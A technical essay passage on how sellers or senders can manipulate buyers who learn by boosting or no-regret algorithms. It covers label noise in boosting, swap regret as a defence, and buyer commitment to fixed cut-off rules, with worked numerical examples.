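$$\sigma(p\mid G)\propto p\,\bigl(1+\sin(1/p)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(p\mid B)\propto p\,\bigl(1-\sin(1/p)\bigr).$$

At $p=\frac{1}{(2k+1/2)\pi}$, for any whole number $k$, the second density is zero and the state is certainly good. At $p=\frac{1}{(2k+3/2)\pi}$, the first is zero and the state is certainly bad. (The paper prints the first formula in both places.) The two prices are about 0.127 and 0.091 for $k=1$, and less than 0.00001 apart for $k=100$. The state that a price reveals therefore switches infinitely often as the price approaches zero, so the lowest interval, however narrow, contains infinitely many prices of each kind.

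Their other repair handles this case by having the algorithm add a small random number to each recorded price and shrink this noise as the data accumulate. Each recorded price could now have come from a range of nearby true prices, so the average value of the good can change only gradually from one recorded price to the next. If buying gains more than $\varepsilon$ at one price and loses more than $\varepsilon$ at another, the two prices must be at least some distance $\delta$ apart. With values between 4 and 10, the right action can then change at most about $6/\delta$ times, ignoring prices where the choice hardly matters. That leaves a finite problem, which boosting can solve.

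Blurring works only where there are enough data, because the noise can swamp the little information available about rarely used prices. The algorithm therefore estimates how densely the seller uses each region and takes a default action, such as refusing, wherever the density falls below a threshold $\gamma$. In the oscillating example, the density is proportional to the price, so the chance of a price below some small $s$ is roughly proportional to $s^2$. Ignoring rare prices therefore removes the lowest prices, where the meaning changes too fast for the algorithm to follow. Ignoring rare prices would not solve the problem if the two densities lacked the factor $p$, but the continuity condition in the proof excludes that case.

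Proposition 5.13 assumes that the seller can use only discrete distributions or continuous ones with bounded density. Under this assumption, if some algorithm can learn a nearly best response when the number of messages is finite, then some form of blurring preserves that ability for continuous prices.

In exchange, the buyer may refuse good offers because they are rare, although the chance of meeting a neglected price is at most the threshold $\gamma$ times the length of the range, or 6% when $\gamma = 0.01$ and the length is 6. The proposition also doesn't specify how fast to reduce the noise. Reducing it slowly leaves neighbouring good and bad prices mixed together for longer, as a coarse grid would, but reducing it quickly lets the right action change more often over the range, which slows boosting.

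Guaranteeing a *nearly* best response also protects the buyer better than it deters the seller. Under the original trap policy, each excluded buyer loses 0.05 per period and the seller's profit rises from 200 to 249, so a response within 0.05 of the best can still make manipulation worthwhile. To prevent this, a designer has to set $\varepsilon$ according to what the seller could gain, but the algorithm was supposed to work without that information.

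### Errors that never average out

In the setting described so far, the noise in the labels fades as sales accumulate. In their conclusion, Cho and Libgober warn that their approach may fail if the noise stays above some fixed level, which they call a well-known problem with boosting. AdaBoost gives extra weight to its past mistakes, so it can end up fitting errors in the records.

The best-known result on noisy labels is in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2010). AdaBoost can be understood as choosing votes to minimise the average of $e^{-yF}$, where $y$ is the recorded label and $F$ is the total vote. Other boosting methods replace this penalty with a different convex function whose slope never gets steeper as $yF$ increases. For every penalty in this broad class and every rate of random label flips between 0 and $1/2$, Long and Servedio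 construct a data set on which boosting classifies every example correctly without flips but gets half of them wrong with flips.

The construction uses only four examples and two simple rules. Each example has two features, each rule outputs one of them as a number between −1 and 1, and the right label is always $+1$. The examples are $(1,0)$, two copies of $(\gamma,-\gamma)$, and $(\gamma,5\gamma)$, for a small positive $\gamma$. The first feature is positive in all four examples, so the first rule alone classifies them all correctly.

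Now suppose we flip 10% of the labels at random and set $\gamma=0.05$. The first rule would need a very large vote to give $(0.05,-0.05)$ a confidently positive total, but that would make the penalty on the flipped copies of $(1,0)$ extremely large. Putting weight on the second rule, which gets $(0.05,0.25)$ right, gives a lower penalty. Minimising AdaBoost's penalty gives votes of about 1.27 and 2.01. The totals are then 1.27 for $(1,0)$, 0.57 for $(0.05,0.25)$ and −0.04 for the two copies of $(0.05,-0.05)$, so the classifier gets both copies wrong.

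Long and Servedio prove that stopping early or limiting the size of the votes does not prevent this kind of failure. They also ran experiments on 100 data sets, each with 4,000 examples and 21 features valued −1 or 1, and flipped 10% of the labels. Before the flips, a simple majority of the features was always right. After 100 rounds of boosting, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost. It was 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, two variants with gentler penalties.

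Many later papers attributed the failure to the convex penalty or to boosting itself. In *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022), Mansour, Nock and Williamson instead attribute it to the kind of classifier the algorithm builds, here a weighted sum of two features. They first extend the negative result to penalties that treat the two labels differently. They then introduce ModaBoost, which can apply each new rule to only part of the data, as a decision tree does. On the same four examples, ModaBoost still fails if it has to build a weighted sum, but it finds the best possible classifier at any noise level if it builds a decision tree. They published this argument in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters Irrespective of Model Choice* (2023). Their analysis assumes that the algorithm has seen every possible message, so it does not cover performance on new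 ones.

The buyer's single cut-offs are a much richer class than the two rules in the counterexample. By adding up enough cut-offs, the buyer can give each of a finite set of prices any total, independently of the others. So can any class that is weakly learnable for all possible labels. If some combination of totals were impossible, there would be weights and labels for which every rule scored exactly zero, which weak learnability excludes. AdaBoost's penalty is then lowest when each price has the total $\tfrac12\ln\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}$ in the direction of its true label, where $\eta$ is the flip rate. This total has the right sign whenever $\eta$ is below $1/2$.

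If the buyer has many sales at each of a finite number of prices and every sale has the same independent chance of a wrong label, the failure that Long and Servedio describe does not arise in the long run. Their warning applies fully when the errors attach to particular prices, for instance because the seller plants false reviews of everything it sells at 9.9. It also applies fully when the buyer uses boosting on rules that each use one part of an offer, as in the experiments with 21 features. Such data sets may be rare in nature, but a sender who designs its own messages could produce one on purpose. None of these papers examines whether a sender would profit from doing so.

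### Boosting methods that tolerate wrong labels

Some boosting methods could already tolerate random flips when the negative result appeared. Long and Servedio point to algorithms that arrange the simple rules in a branching structure instead of a vote and tolerate any flip rate below $1/2$. These algorithms divide the data into separate bins, so they work best when data is plentiful. Another approach uses a non-convex penalty, which stops one badly misclassified example from dominating. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experimental support for BrownBoost, an algorithm of this kind.

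Uniform random flips are a mild form of noise, and a seller that can influence the records would choose which ones to corrupt. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise*, let the flip rate vary from message to message, up to a known limit $\eta$ below $1/2$. They give the first efficient boosting algorithm for this case, and its error can be brought as close to $\eta$ as desired. If the limit is 10%, though, the guarantee allows an error of about 10% even when most messages' labels are flipped much less often.

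Agnostic boosting makes no assumption about the source of the errors, and its goal is only to do nearly as well as the best rule in some comparison class. This usually takes more data or more computing. *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting* (2025) reduces the amount of data needed under fairly general conditions. *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time* (2026) presents the first algorithm that needs close to the minimum amount of data and runs in polynomial time when the other parameters are fixed.

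*Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (Mazuelas and Álvarez, 2025) addresses deliberate corruption. Its method, RMBoost, minimises the worst error over all distributions of messages and labels under which the simple rules would perform about as well as they did in the data. The guarantee covers an adversary that always flips the labels it considers most influential. The extra error grows with twice the share of wrong labels, multiplied by how far the corrupted data move the votes from their ideal values. *ITBoost* (2026) detects noisy examples by how irregular their errors look over successive rounds. It excludes adversarial noise because systematic corruption leaves regular patterns, similar to those of examples that are merely hard to learn.

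RMBoost's guarantee requires the messages to have the same distribution in the training data as in later use. This condition is met if the sender has committed to a policy. But like the other guarantees, it limits only the average error over all messages, and a seller needs just a few prices to work in its favour. In the policy built around 9.4, for example, the seller relies on what 60 buyers do at a single price.

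## What if the sender changes its messages while the receiver learns?

Boosting deters the seller because the buyer's records eventually settle, but they settle only if the seller keeps to one policy. A seller free to change its policy can push the running total that determines a price's label far below zero early on, then profit from those losses for a long time.

Suppose the 60 limited buyers use boosting with estimated labels, while the other 40 always know the seller's current policy. For the first 200 periods, the seller charges 9.9 whenever the state is L and more than 10 whenever it is H. The 40 refuse, and so do the 60 after one bad purchase. About 100 offers of 9.9 in L lower the running total at that price to −590. From then on, the seller charges 3.99 in L and 9.9 in H. Each H period adds only 0.1 to the total, so the 60 keep refusing 9.9 for about 5,900 H periods. Meanwhile, the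 seller earns 399 in each L period and 156 in each H period, when only the 40 buy.

Over all 12,000 periods, the seller averages about 273 per period, compared with at most 200 from rational buyers and 141 from the original trap when the 60 use boosting. With smaller discounts the average approaches 280, the same limit as before. The seller now sets the trap at an earlier date instead of at a price between two good prices.

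Forgetting old sales would not help the 60 much. If they looked only at the last 20 times the seller charged 9.9, one bad offer in every 20 would keep them from buying. Each bad offer costs the seller one L period of sales, worth about 400, but protects 19 H periods worth 156 each, provided the 40 know when the bad offer is coming.

### Regret and swap regret

By the usual standard for learning against a changing opponent, the 60 buyers have nothing to correct. That standard is regret, measured here against the best single action in hindsight:

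$$\text{Regret}=\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a_t),$$

where $u_t(a)$ is the payoff of action $a$ in round $t$ and $a_t$ is the action the learner took. For example, take ten sales at a price of 6, of which four would gain the buyer 4 and six would lose 2. Buying every time gains 4 in total, so a buyer who refused every time has a regret of 4. Over the 12,000 periods above, always buying at 9.9 would have lost 590 and then gained 590, so the 60 have almost no regret about refusing.

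A no-regret algorithm keeps average regret close to zero in the long run, whatever the sequence of payoffs. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains why the simplest method, follow the leader, fails to do this. Follow the leader picks the action with the highest total payoff so far. It is optimal when every round is an independent draw from the same distribution, as in the algorithm game with a fixed sender. But when there are two actions, an opponent can make the current leader yield nothing in every round, even though each action yields a payoff in about half the rounds. Any deterministic method has the same weakness, because the opponent can predict its choice.

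A no-regret learner must therefore randomise. One standard method is exponential weights. After each round, it multiplies each action's weight by a factor that grows with the action's latest payoff, then chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight. With $k$ actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and a suitable learning rate, its average regret after $n$ rounds is at most $2\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.017.

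Exponential weights still almost always chooses the action that has done best so far. Braverman and colleagues call such algorithms mean-based. An algorithm is $\gamma$-mean-based if it chooses an action with probability at most $\gamma$ whenever that action's total payoff trails another's by more than $\gamma T$. With $T=10{,}000$ rounds and $\gamma=0.01$, an action whose total payoff is more than 100 behind another's has at most a 1% chance of being chosen. Several widely used no-regret algorithms have this property.

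Swap regret is a stricter test. It measures how much more a learner would have earned by replacing each action, wherever it was used, with some other action:

$$\text{Swap regret}=\max_{\phi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u_t(\phi(a_t))-u_t(a_t)\bigr],$$

where $\phi$ assigns a replacement to every action. Suppose a shop orders from supplier A for 50 days and earns 3 a day, then from supplier B for 50 days and earns 1 a day. Staying with A would have lost 1 a day in the second half. B would have earned nothing in the first half, and supplier C would have earned nothing in the first half but 2 a day in the second. The shop earned 200, while no single supplier would have earned it more than 100, so it has no regret. But replacing B with C would have added 50, which is its swap regret.

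### Bargains first, high prices later

Braverman and colleagues designed their schedule of giveaways followed by high prices to exploit a mean-based buyer whose value for the good varies from round to round. In their example, each round's value is a random draw that comes out at 1/4 half the time, while 1/2 and 1 each come up a quarter of the time. The buyer sees the value, keeps a separate record for each value, and bids either 0 or 1. A bid of 1 wins the good at a price the seller has set for that round, while a bid of 0 wins nothing and costs nothing.

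Suppose there are 1,200 rounds. The seller gives the good away for the first 600 and charges 1 for the rest, and the three records then develop differently:

- With a value of 1, the buyer bids 1 throughout, because paying 1 is never a loss.
- With a value of 1/2, the buyer gains 1/2 from each free purchase and then loses 1/2 from each paid one. The record stays positive until the last round, so the buyer never stops.
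- With a value of 1/4, the buyer gains 1/4 and then loses 3/4 each time, so the record reaches zero around round 800 and the buyer stops.

The seller therefore collects 1 per round in rounds 601 to 800 and 1 in every second round after that, for a total of 400. The best fixed price would have earned 300. The good was worth 600 to the buyer over the whole period. The seller can collect almost all of that 600 by offering more bids and carefully timing their changes from free to expensive.

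This scheme works only if the buyer is willing to bid more than the good is worth. A buyer who never overbids is harder to exploit, but the seller can still earn 350 in the example. The seller always accepts a bid of 1/2 and charges 1/2, but accepts bids of 1/4 only after round 400. When the good is worth 1, the buyer keeps paying 1/2 to the end, because the total gain from bidding 1/4 never reaches the total gain from bidding 1/2.

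Braverman and colleagues argue that a buyer who keeps paying 1 for something worth 1/2 looks foolish only to someone who knows the seller's schedule. As far as the buyer knows, a run of high prices could be temporary.

From round 800 on, the buyer with a value of 1/2 would do better to act as the buyer with a value of 1/4 does, and the buyer's other records show this. Their remedy therefore adds, for each value, the options of bidding as the buyer would with a lower value, and requires low regret about those options too. A buyer who meets this requirement behaves, on average, like someone with no reason to misreport a value in an honest auction. The seller can then earn no more per round in the long run than it would from the best fixed price.

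The remedy swaps values rather than actions. Tao Lin and Yiling Chen note in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* that low swap regret about actions alone does not always protect a learner with private information, such as a value the seller cannot see.

### What a strategic player can guarantee

When the learner has no private information, swap regret is the right test of whether a strategic player can manipulate it. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove this for any repeated game with finitely many actions between a strategic player and a learner. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can get by committing first to a strategy against an opponent who responds rationally.

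The strategic player can always get close to this value against a no-regret learner. It slightly adjusts its Stackelberg strategy so that the response it wants is strictly better for the learner than any other. Every other response then lowers the learner's payoff by a fixed amount, so the share of rounds in which a no-regret learner chooses one must shrink to zero. The proof assumes that the learner has no action that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats.

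Against a no-swap-regret learner, the strategic player cannot get more than the Stackelberg value. Each action $b$ that the learner uses must be close to a best response to the strategic player's average strategy over the rounds in which the learner chose $b$. If another action were clearly better against that average, the learner could gain by replacing $b$ with it, and would have swap regret. So the strategic player earns no more in those rounds than it would by committing to that average, and committing to any strategy earns at most the Stackelberg value. This argument doesn't depend on the order of the rounds, so the strategic player gains nothing by changing its strategy over time.

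Ordinary no-regret learning gives the same protection if the learner has only two actions. The gain from switching to the other action in every round equals the gain from always playing the first action plus the gain from always playing the second, and a no-regret learner keeps both of these gains small.

For this reason, early bargains fail in the market with 100 buyers if all of them run the same program and always decide alike. Suppose the seller charges 6 in one H period to build trust. Each buyer gains 4, which is enough to offset the losses on two later purchases at 6 in state L. Compared with the honest policy, the seller earns 450 less in the H period and 200 more in each of the two L periods, so it ends up 50 behind. More generally, buyers with no regret about refusing cannot lose money on average, so total revenue is at most the total value of what they buy. Rubinstein's bound of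 200 relies only on this fact about buyers.

### A game worked round by round

A strategic player can exploit a mean-based learner that has three actions. Deng and colleagues prove this with a game in which the strategic player chooses Top or Bottom and the learner chooses Left, Mid or Right. Each cell gives the strategic player's payoff and then the learner's. The learner's payoff for Left against Top can be any small positive number, here 0.1.

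| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The strategic player would like to play Bottom against Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the strategic player loses 2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it earns at most 0 against Right and exactly 0 against Left. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

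Suppose the strategic player chooses Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500, against a learner who always picks the action with the highest total so far.

| After round | Left's total | Mid's total | Right's total | Learner's next choice | Strategic player's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right | 0 |
| 750 | −200 | −250 | 0 | Right | 400 |
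| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | none | 900 |

In the first half, Left builds up a small lead and Mid falls far behind. Left loses its lead within the first 50 rounds of the second half. Mid is the best action in every round of that half, but it needs all 500 rounds to recover. Right is not the best action in either half, but its total is the highest for 450 rounds. The strategic player averages 0.9 per round, and this average approaches 1 as the payoff of 0.1 shrinks.

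The learner ends with a total of 0. It would also have earned 0 by playing Mid or Right in every round, so it has no regret. Its swap regret is 450, because it would have gained 1 in each of the 450 rounds by replacing Right with Mid. A no-swap-regret learner would switch to Mid soon after the change, and the strategic player would then lose 2 per round.

A mean-based learner's next choice depends only on its totals, so Deng and colleagues treat the strategic player's problem as steering those totals along a profitable path. They leave open how to compute the best path.

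### Changing what a message means

A receiver that learns from messages can keep a separate record for each message. Its contextual regret is how much more it would have earned by using the best fixed response to each message. Contextual swap regret lets the alternative response depend on both the message and the action the receiver took.

Lin and Chen show that a sender can exploit mean-based receivers by changing what a message means after the receivers have learned it. Their example replaces Top and Bottom in the game above with hidden states A and B. The payoffs are the same, except that Mid in state B earns the sender 0 instead of −2. Both states are equally likely, and no fixed way of sending messages earns the sender more than 0.

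In the first half of a 2,000-round game, the sender uses message 1 for state A and message 2 for state B. The receiver learns to answer message 1 with Left and message 2 with Mid, and the sender earns nothing. In the second half, the sender starts using message 1 for state B. The receiver's record for message 1 then develops exactly as in the table above, so it answers Right about 450 times, and the sender earns 900.

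The printed proof has the sender use message 2 for state A in the second half and treats this as no loss. In the paper's payoff table, however, the sender loses 2 when the receiver plays Mid in state A, which would cancel the whole gain. The argument works if the sender instead uses a third, previously unused message for state A, because the receiver soon learns to answer it with Left. The sender then averages 0.45 per round, and the average gets close to 0.5 as the small payoff for Left shrinks.

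Changing its messages while the receiver learns does not help the sender if the receiver has low contextual swap regret. Lin and Chen prove this by treating each pair of a message and the receiver's action as one longer message. The sender's behaviour, averaged over time, is then equivalent to a fixed strategy for sending these longer messages, and low swap regret means that the receiver responds almost optimally to that strategy. The result holds even if the sender knows the state and the receiver's algorithm, and sees the receiver's current rule before choosing how to send messages.

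### How close to the Stackelberg value?

Lin and Chen also calculate how fast the sender's average payoff approaches the Stackelberg value $U^*$. Suppose that the receiver's contextual swap regret is at most $r$ per round, and that $r$ is small enough for the theorem to apply. The sender can then guarantee at least the left-hand side of this range and can never get more than the right-hand side:

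$$U^*-4B\sqrt{\Bigl(1+\frac{2}{p_0}\Bigr)\frac{r}{G}}\qquad\text{to}\qquad U^*+2B\Bigl(1+\frac{2}{p_0}\Bigr)\frac{r}{G}.$$

Here $B$ is the largest magnitude of the sender's payoff and $p_0$ is the probability of the rarest state. Each of the receiver's actions is better than all the others by at least $G$ under some belief about the state. The lower limit requires only low contextual regret, but the upper limit requires low swap regret.

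So the receiver's mistakes can hurt the sender much more than they can help. If $r$ falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the possible gain shrinks by a factor of 100, but the possible loss shrinks by a factor of only 10. A persuasion problem in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020), adapted from earlier work, illustrates why. A drug company designs clinical trials, and a regulator uses the results to decide which drugs to approve. One drug in three is good. Suppose the regulator gains 1 by approving a good drug and loses 1 by approving a bad one, while the company wants as many approvals as possible.

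Like the broker in the earlier persuasion example, the company does best by recommending every good drug and half of the bad ones, which leaves the regulator indifferent between approving and rejecting a recommended drug. Two thirds of all drugs then get approval. If the regulator's average payoff falls 0.01 short of the best possible and its mistakes favour the company, it can approve at most one extra bad drug in every hundred drugs, because each one lowers its total payoff by 1. Approvals then rise from 66.7% to at most 67.7%.

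If the regulator's mistakes go against the company, the regulator can reject recommended drugs without losing anything, so the company has to recommend fewer bad ones. If this leaves the regulator an average gain of $e$ per drug, recommendations fall to $2/3-e$, and the regulator can still reject a fraction $0.01/e$ of them. Raising $e$ therefore reduces rejections but also reduces recommendations. The company does best at $e\approx0.082$, where the regulator can reject about 12% of recommended drugs and approvals fall to 51.3%. The square root comes from balancing the loss from rejections against the loss from making fewer recommendations.

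In the one-shot problem, the company needs the regulator to believe that it will stick to its trial design. The seller in the trap market needed a contract to make the same kind of commitment. Against a regulator that learns with low swap regret, the company does not have to promise anything, because keeping to one design is nearly the best the company can do in the long run.

Low swap regret limits what the sender can gain, but it does not give the receiver a good outcome. At the Stackelberg value, the regulator approves as many bad drugs as good ones and gains nothing from the trials.

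### When nobody knows how often the state is good

In Lin and Chen's model, the states come from a fixed distribution. Camara and colleagues drop this assumption and let drugs arrive one at a time in an arbitrary sequence. Both sides learn each drug's quality only after the decision. The company wants to do nearly as well as it would have done by always using the trial design that is best in hindsight, given how the regulator would have learned from that design.

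Low regret on the regulator's side is not enough for this. Suppose the regulator has its own way of telling good drugs from bad. If it uses this knowledge, it approves a third of all drugs under any reasonable trial, whereas if it ignores the knowledge, the best trial gets two thirds approved. The regulator can satisfy the usual regret condition by doing either, or by choosing between them based on the company's first trial. In that last case, an unlucky first trial could leave the company permanently with the lower approval rate.

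Camara and colleagues compare this to a hare that has an hour to cover a mile, because we can infer almost nothing from the deadline about how the hare will run. They therefore propose a tighter standard, counterfactual internal regret, which requires the regulator to do as well as if it had fully used any information that can be inferred from how it behaves or would have behaved under other trial designs. A regulator that would exploit its knowledge under one design must exploit it under all of them.

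Given this standard, the company can forecast the share of good drugs from past data and choose a trial that works well even if the regulator's response is slightly wrong. If the regulator knows no more than the company, the company's regret disappears in the long run, under some further conditions on the game. But learning can be slow, because the forecasting error in the bound shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many drugs. If the regulator may know more, some regret can remain forever. In the drug example with one good drug in three, it can be as large as a third of all drugs, which is the difference between what an uninformed regulator approves and what a fully informed one approves.

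In this model, the company designs its trials without reacting to the regulator's past decisions. This assumption is deliberate, because if the company did react, a far-sighted regulator might reject good drugs now to get more informative trials later, and would be right to accept some regret in exchange.

### What protection costs

When a learner faces one opponent, no guarantee weaker than low swap regret prevents manipulation equally well. According to *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025), every no-regret algorithm that leaves the opponent nothing to gain from changing strategy over time must also have no swap regret. No algorithm does better than a no-swap-regret algorithm in the long run against every possible opponent, although one may do better against a particular opponent. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) studies which algorithm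 to choose when the learner has only a probability distribution over what the opponent wants, and uses no-swap-regret algorithms as a building block.

Hartline describes a standard way to get low swap regret, which Blum and Mansour published in 2007. It turns any no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one by running a separate copy for each action. Copy $i$ suggests probabilities $q_i(j)$ for using each action $j$ in place of action $i$. The learner then chooses probabilities $p$ that these suggestions leave unchanged:

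$$p_j=\sum_i p_i\,q_i(j)\quad\text{for every action } j.$$

Copy $i$ learns from each round in proportion to $p_i$, so it removes the regret about action $i$. For one learner, this adds a modest amount of computation, since finding $p$ requires solving a system of linear equations in each round.

The method also needs more data. Lin and Chen give bounds for a receiver who runs a separate algorithm for each message and sees only the payoff of the action taken. With $|A|$ actions and $|S|$ messages, contextual regret grows like $\sqrt{|A||S|T}$ and contextual swap regret like $|A|\sqrt{|S|T}$. By these bounds, the receiver needs about $|A|$ times as many rounds to bring average swap regret below a given level as to bring average ordinary regret below it. The number of rounds is also proportional to the number of messages, so a seller who uses 100 prices instead of three makes learning about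 33 times slower.

Protecting several learners at once is much harder. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that a strategic player can manipulate a group even if every member has no swap regret. The trap in time is an example. The 60 buyers have almost no swap regret over the 12,000 periods, and the 40 respond optimally at every date. But the seller's costs depend on how many buy together, and the seller makes the two groups act differently in state H by changing its policy. The best fixed policy against the same buyers exploits ties, as in the earlier case with a price of 9.4, and earns less than 238.

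Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that protect the whole group if every learner uses them. The learners do not need to know what the strategic player wants, which suits their example of an online marketplace whose owner has more information than its sellers. But in every round, the algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium of a game among the learners, and computer scientists know no fast general way to do this. Collina and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable in general. The 40 informed buyers in the trap market would also have little reason to take part, since they gain 0.1 each time they buy at 9.9.

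### Evidence from advertising auctions

The best-known field evidence on regret comes from Bing, where advertisers bid repeatedly for space beside search results. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos studied these bids in 2015, and Braverman and colleagues report that the bidding was largely consistent with no-regret learning. For most bidders, there was some value per click at which they would have had no regret.

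This supports the assumption that real bidders have low regret, but it is weaker evidence that the manipulation would work. The advertisers' true values were unknown, so the test could use whichever value best fit each bidder's record. A fully rational bidder would also pass the test because, as Hartline points out, responding optimally leaves no regret. The finding therefore does not show whether the bidders were mean-based, which a seller would need to know before offering bargains and then overcharging. The study is also more than ten years old and may not apply to the bidding software advertisers use now.

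On the seller's side, Braverman and colleagues mention only anecdotal evidence that search engines change their minimum prices over time, even for advertisers who are the only bidders for a keyword. This kind of manipulation requires such changes, but a search engine could also change its minimum prices for ordinary reasons, such as shifts in demand.

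## Can a receiver gain by fixing a simple rule in advance?

The schemes so far depend on buyers changing their rule in response to the seller's prices. The trap price leads the 60 limited buyers to settle on a cut-off that suits the seller, and early losses lead a learning buyer to refuse later bargains. If buyers instead fix their rule before the seller sets any price and never refit it, the seller has to take the rule as given, and a single cut-off can work in the buyers' favour.

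### Buying only at 1 or less

Suppose all 100 buyers commit to buying only at a price of 1 or less. In state L, production costs nothing, so the seller earns the most, 100, by charging exactly 1. In state H, selling at 1 would bring in 100 and cost 1,050, so the seller charges more and sells nothing. Each buyer gains 3 in half of all periods, so the average per period is 1.5 for each buyer and 50 for the seller.

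Under the honest policy, rational buyers gain almost nothing and the seller earns almost 200. The same units are sold in both cases, so the buyers' gain comes entirely from the seller's profit. The seller would choose these prices without a contract, since each is its best choice in the corresponding state. A trap would be useless, because a bad price no longer affects what buyers do at other prices.

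The exact position of the cut-off matters when buyers fix their rule in advance. Buyers who refit their rule to prices of 3.6, 7 and 9.9 do equally well with a cut-off at 4 or at 6. But if they committed to the rule "buy below 5", the seller would charge 4.99 in L for a good worth 4.

The 60 limited buyers can gain from a fixed rule even if the other 40 keep responding rationally. Suppose the 60 fix their cut-off at 1.7, and the seller then commits to a policy, as in Rubinstein's model. In L, a price just under 4 would attract only the 40 and bring in almost 160, so the seller prefers to charge 1.7 and sell to all 100 buyers for a total of 170. In H, it charges 9.9 and earns 156 from the 40. Each of the 60 gains 1.15 per period, compared with 0.19 under the trap policy. A cut-off of 1 would not work, because the seller would then earn more in L by selling only to the 40.

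A fixed cut-off can also be too low for any trade to happen. If each unit cost 1.5 to produce in L, the seller would refuse to sell at 1, and buyers would miss a good worth 2.5 more than its cost. Suppose all 100 buyers know only that the unit cost in L is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4. With a cut-off of $k$, they buy in a fraction $k/4$ of L periods and gain $4-k$ each time. Their average gain in L, $k(4-k)/4$, is highest at $k=2$, where it equals 1, but half of the worthwhile sales in L then don't happen.

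The rule is also hard to keep. If the seller charges 3, the buyer gains at least 1 by buying in either state, so a buyer free to reconsider would accept. A seller who expects buyers to abandon the rule will charge just under 4.

The rule still works if up to 25 of the 100 buyers defect by accepting any price below 4. With 25 defectors, a price of 3.99 in L brings in 99.75, slightly less than the 100 from charging 1. With 26, it brings in 103.74, so the seller switches to 3.99 and the other 74 buyers get nothing. A cut-off of 0.10 would give each buyer 1.95 per period, but three defectors would be enough to make the seller switch.

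### Making the sender choose a particular offer

Proposition 5.11 in Cho and Libgober's paper extends this idea to offers with several parts. It assumes that the sender's gain from acceptance is the same in every state and is concave in the offer, meaning that a weighted average of two offers gives the sender at least the same weighted average of their gains. Then, for any offer $p^*$ that the sender would rather have accepted than refused, the receiver can find a single-threshold rule that leads the sender to make that offer.

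For example, suppose an offer consists of a price $x$ and a warranty of $w$ years, and the seller gains $x-w^2$ if the buyer accepts. The buyer wants a two-year warranty at a price of 5, which leaves the seller a gain of 1. The buyer commits to accepting only if

$$x\le 4w-3.$$

The seller will charge the highest price the rule allows, so its gain is $4w-3-w^2$. This is highest at $w=2$, where the price is 5 and the gain is 1. With a warranty of one year or three years, the seller would gain nothing.

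The general argument uses the supporting hyperplane theorem, which says that a flat boundary can touch a convex set at any point on its edge and leave the whole set on one side. The printed proof places $p^*$ where the sender is indifferent between acceptance and refusal, although the proposition assumes a strict preference. Using the set of offers that are at least as good for the sender as $p^*$ fixes this. This set is convex because the sender's gain is concave, so a flat boundary can touch it at $p^*$. The receiver then accepts only offers on the boundary or on the side opposite the set. None of these offers is better for the sender than $p^*$, and $p^*$ is better than a refusal.

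Ties are still possible. If the seller cares only about the total of a two-part price, it is indifferent to how that total is split, so the rule cannot make it choose a particular split.

The market in our running example violates the proposition's first assumption because the seller's costs depend on the state. The cut-off at 1 leads to a sale at a price of 1 in state L but no sale in state H.

Cho and Libgober use the proposition to explain why a designer would want cut-off rules in the hypothesis class. A designer who knew the market could fix one cut-off and do better than a rational receiver. Their next proposition generalizes the trap, which works when an algorithm chooses among the same cut-offs by fitting them to data. A designer who leaves the choice of cut-off to the data therefore loses the bargaining advantage.

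### How a limited player can gain from its limits

Cho and Libgober credit a similar observation to Gilboa and Samet's *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality: The Tyranny of the Weak* (1989), which studies a repeated game between a fully rational player and one limited to strategies that a connected finite automaton can carry out. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of internal states, which determine its next action and change in response to what the opponent does. It is connected if it can get from any state to any other, so it cannot punish the opponent forever for one early move.

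Gilboa and Samet show that the rational player has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other against every such machine. Intuitively, a patient player can experiment until it knows how the machine responds, then play the best reply. The time spent experimenting doesn't affect the player's long-run average payoff, and connectedness ensures that the experiments do no permanent damage.

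The limited player knows that the rational player will adapt to whatever machine it faces, so it can choose a machine to which the best reply suits the limited player. Gilboa and Samet call this "blackmail". The rule "buy only at 1 or less" is a very simple machine of this kind. A seller who tries higher prices in L will sell nothing at them and eventually settle for 1.

Blackmail fails in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, because the limited player has no shared gain to withhold. Gilboa and Samet prove that the rational player in such a game can hold the limited player's long-run payoff down to the amount the limited player could guarantee itself against any opponent. In the market, a commitment to refuse a price of 3 can change what the seller does because refusing leaves both sides worse off.

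### Recommendations that lower prices

A fixed rule can be more flexible than a single cut-off if it also depends on the product's value to the buyer. Ichihashi and Smolin (2025), in *Buyer-Optimal Algorithmic Recommendations*, work out the best such rule for a shopping assistant. The seller knows its cost but not the product's value to the buyer. The algorithm uses that value and the posted price to determine whether to recommend the product. The buyer sees only the recommendation and the price, and cannot buy without a recommendation. Both the buyer and the seller know the algorithm before the seller sets the price.

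The seller cannot use prices to mislead the buyer, because it does not know the value and its cost is unrelated to the value. The buyer's problem is that the seller may charge too much.

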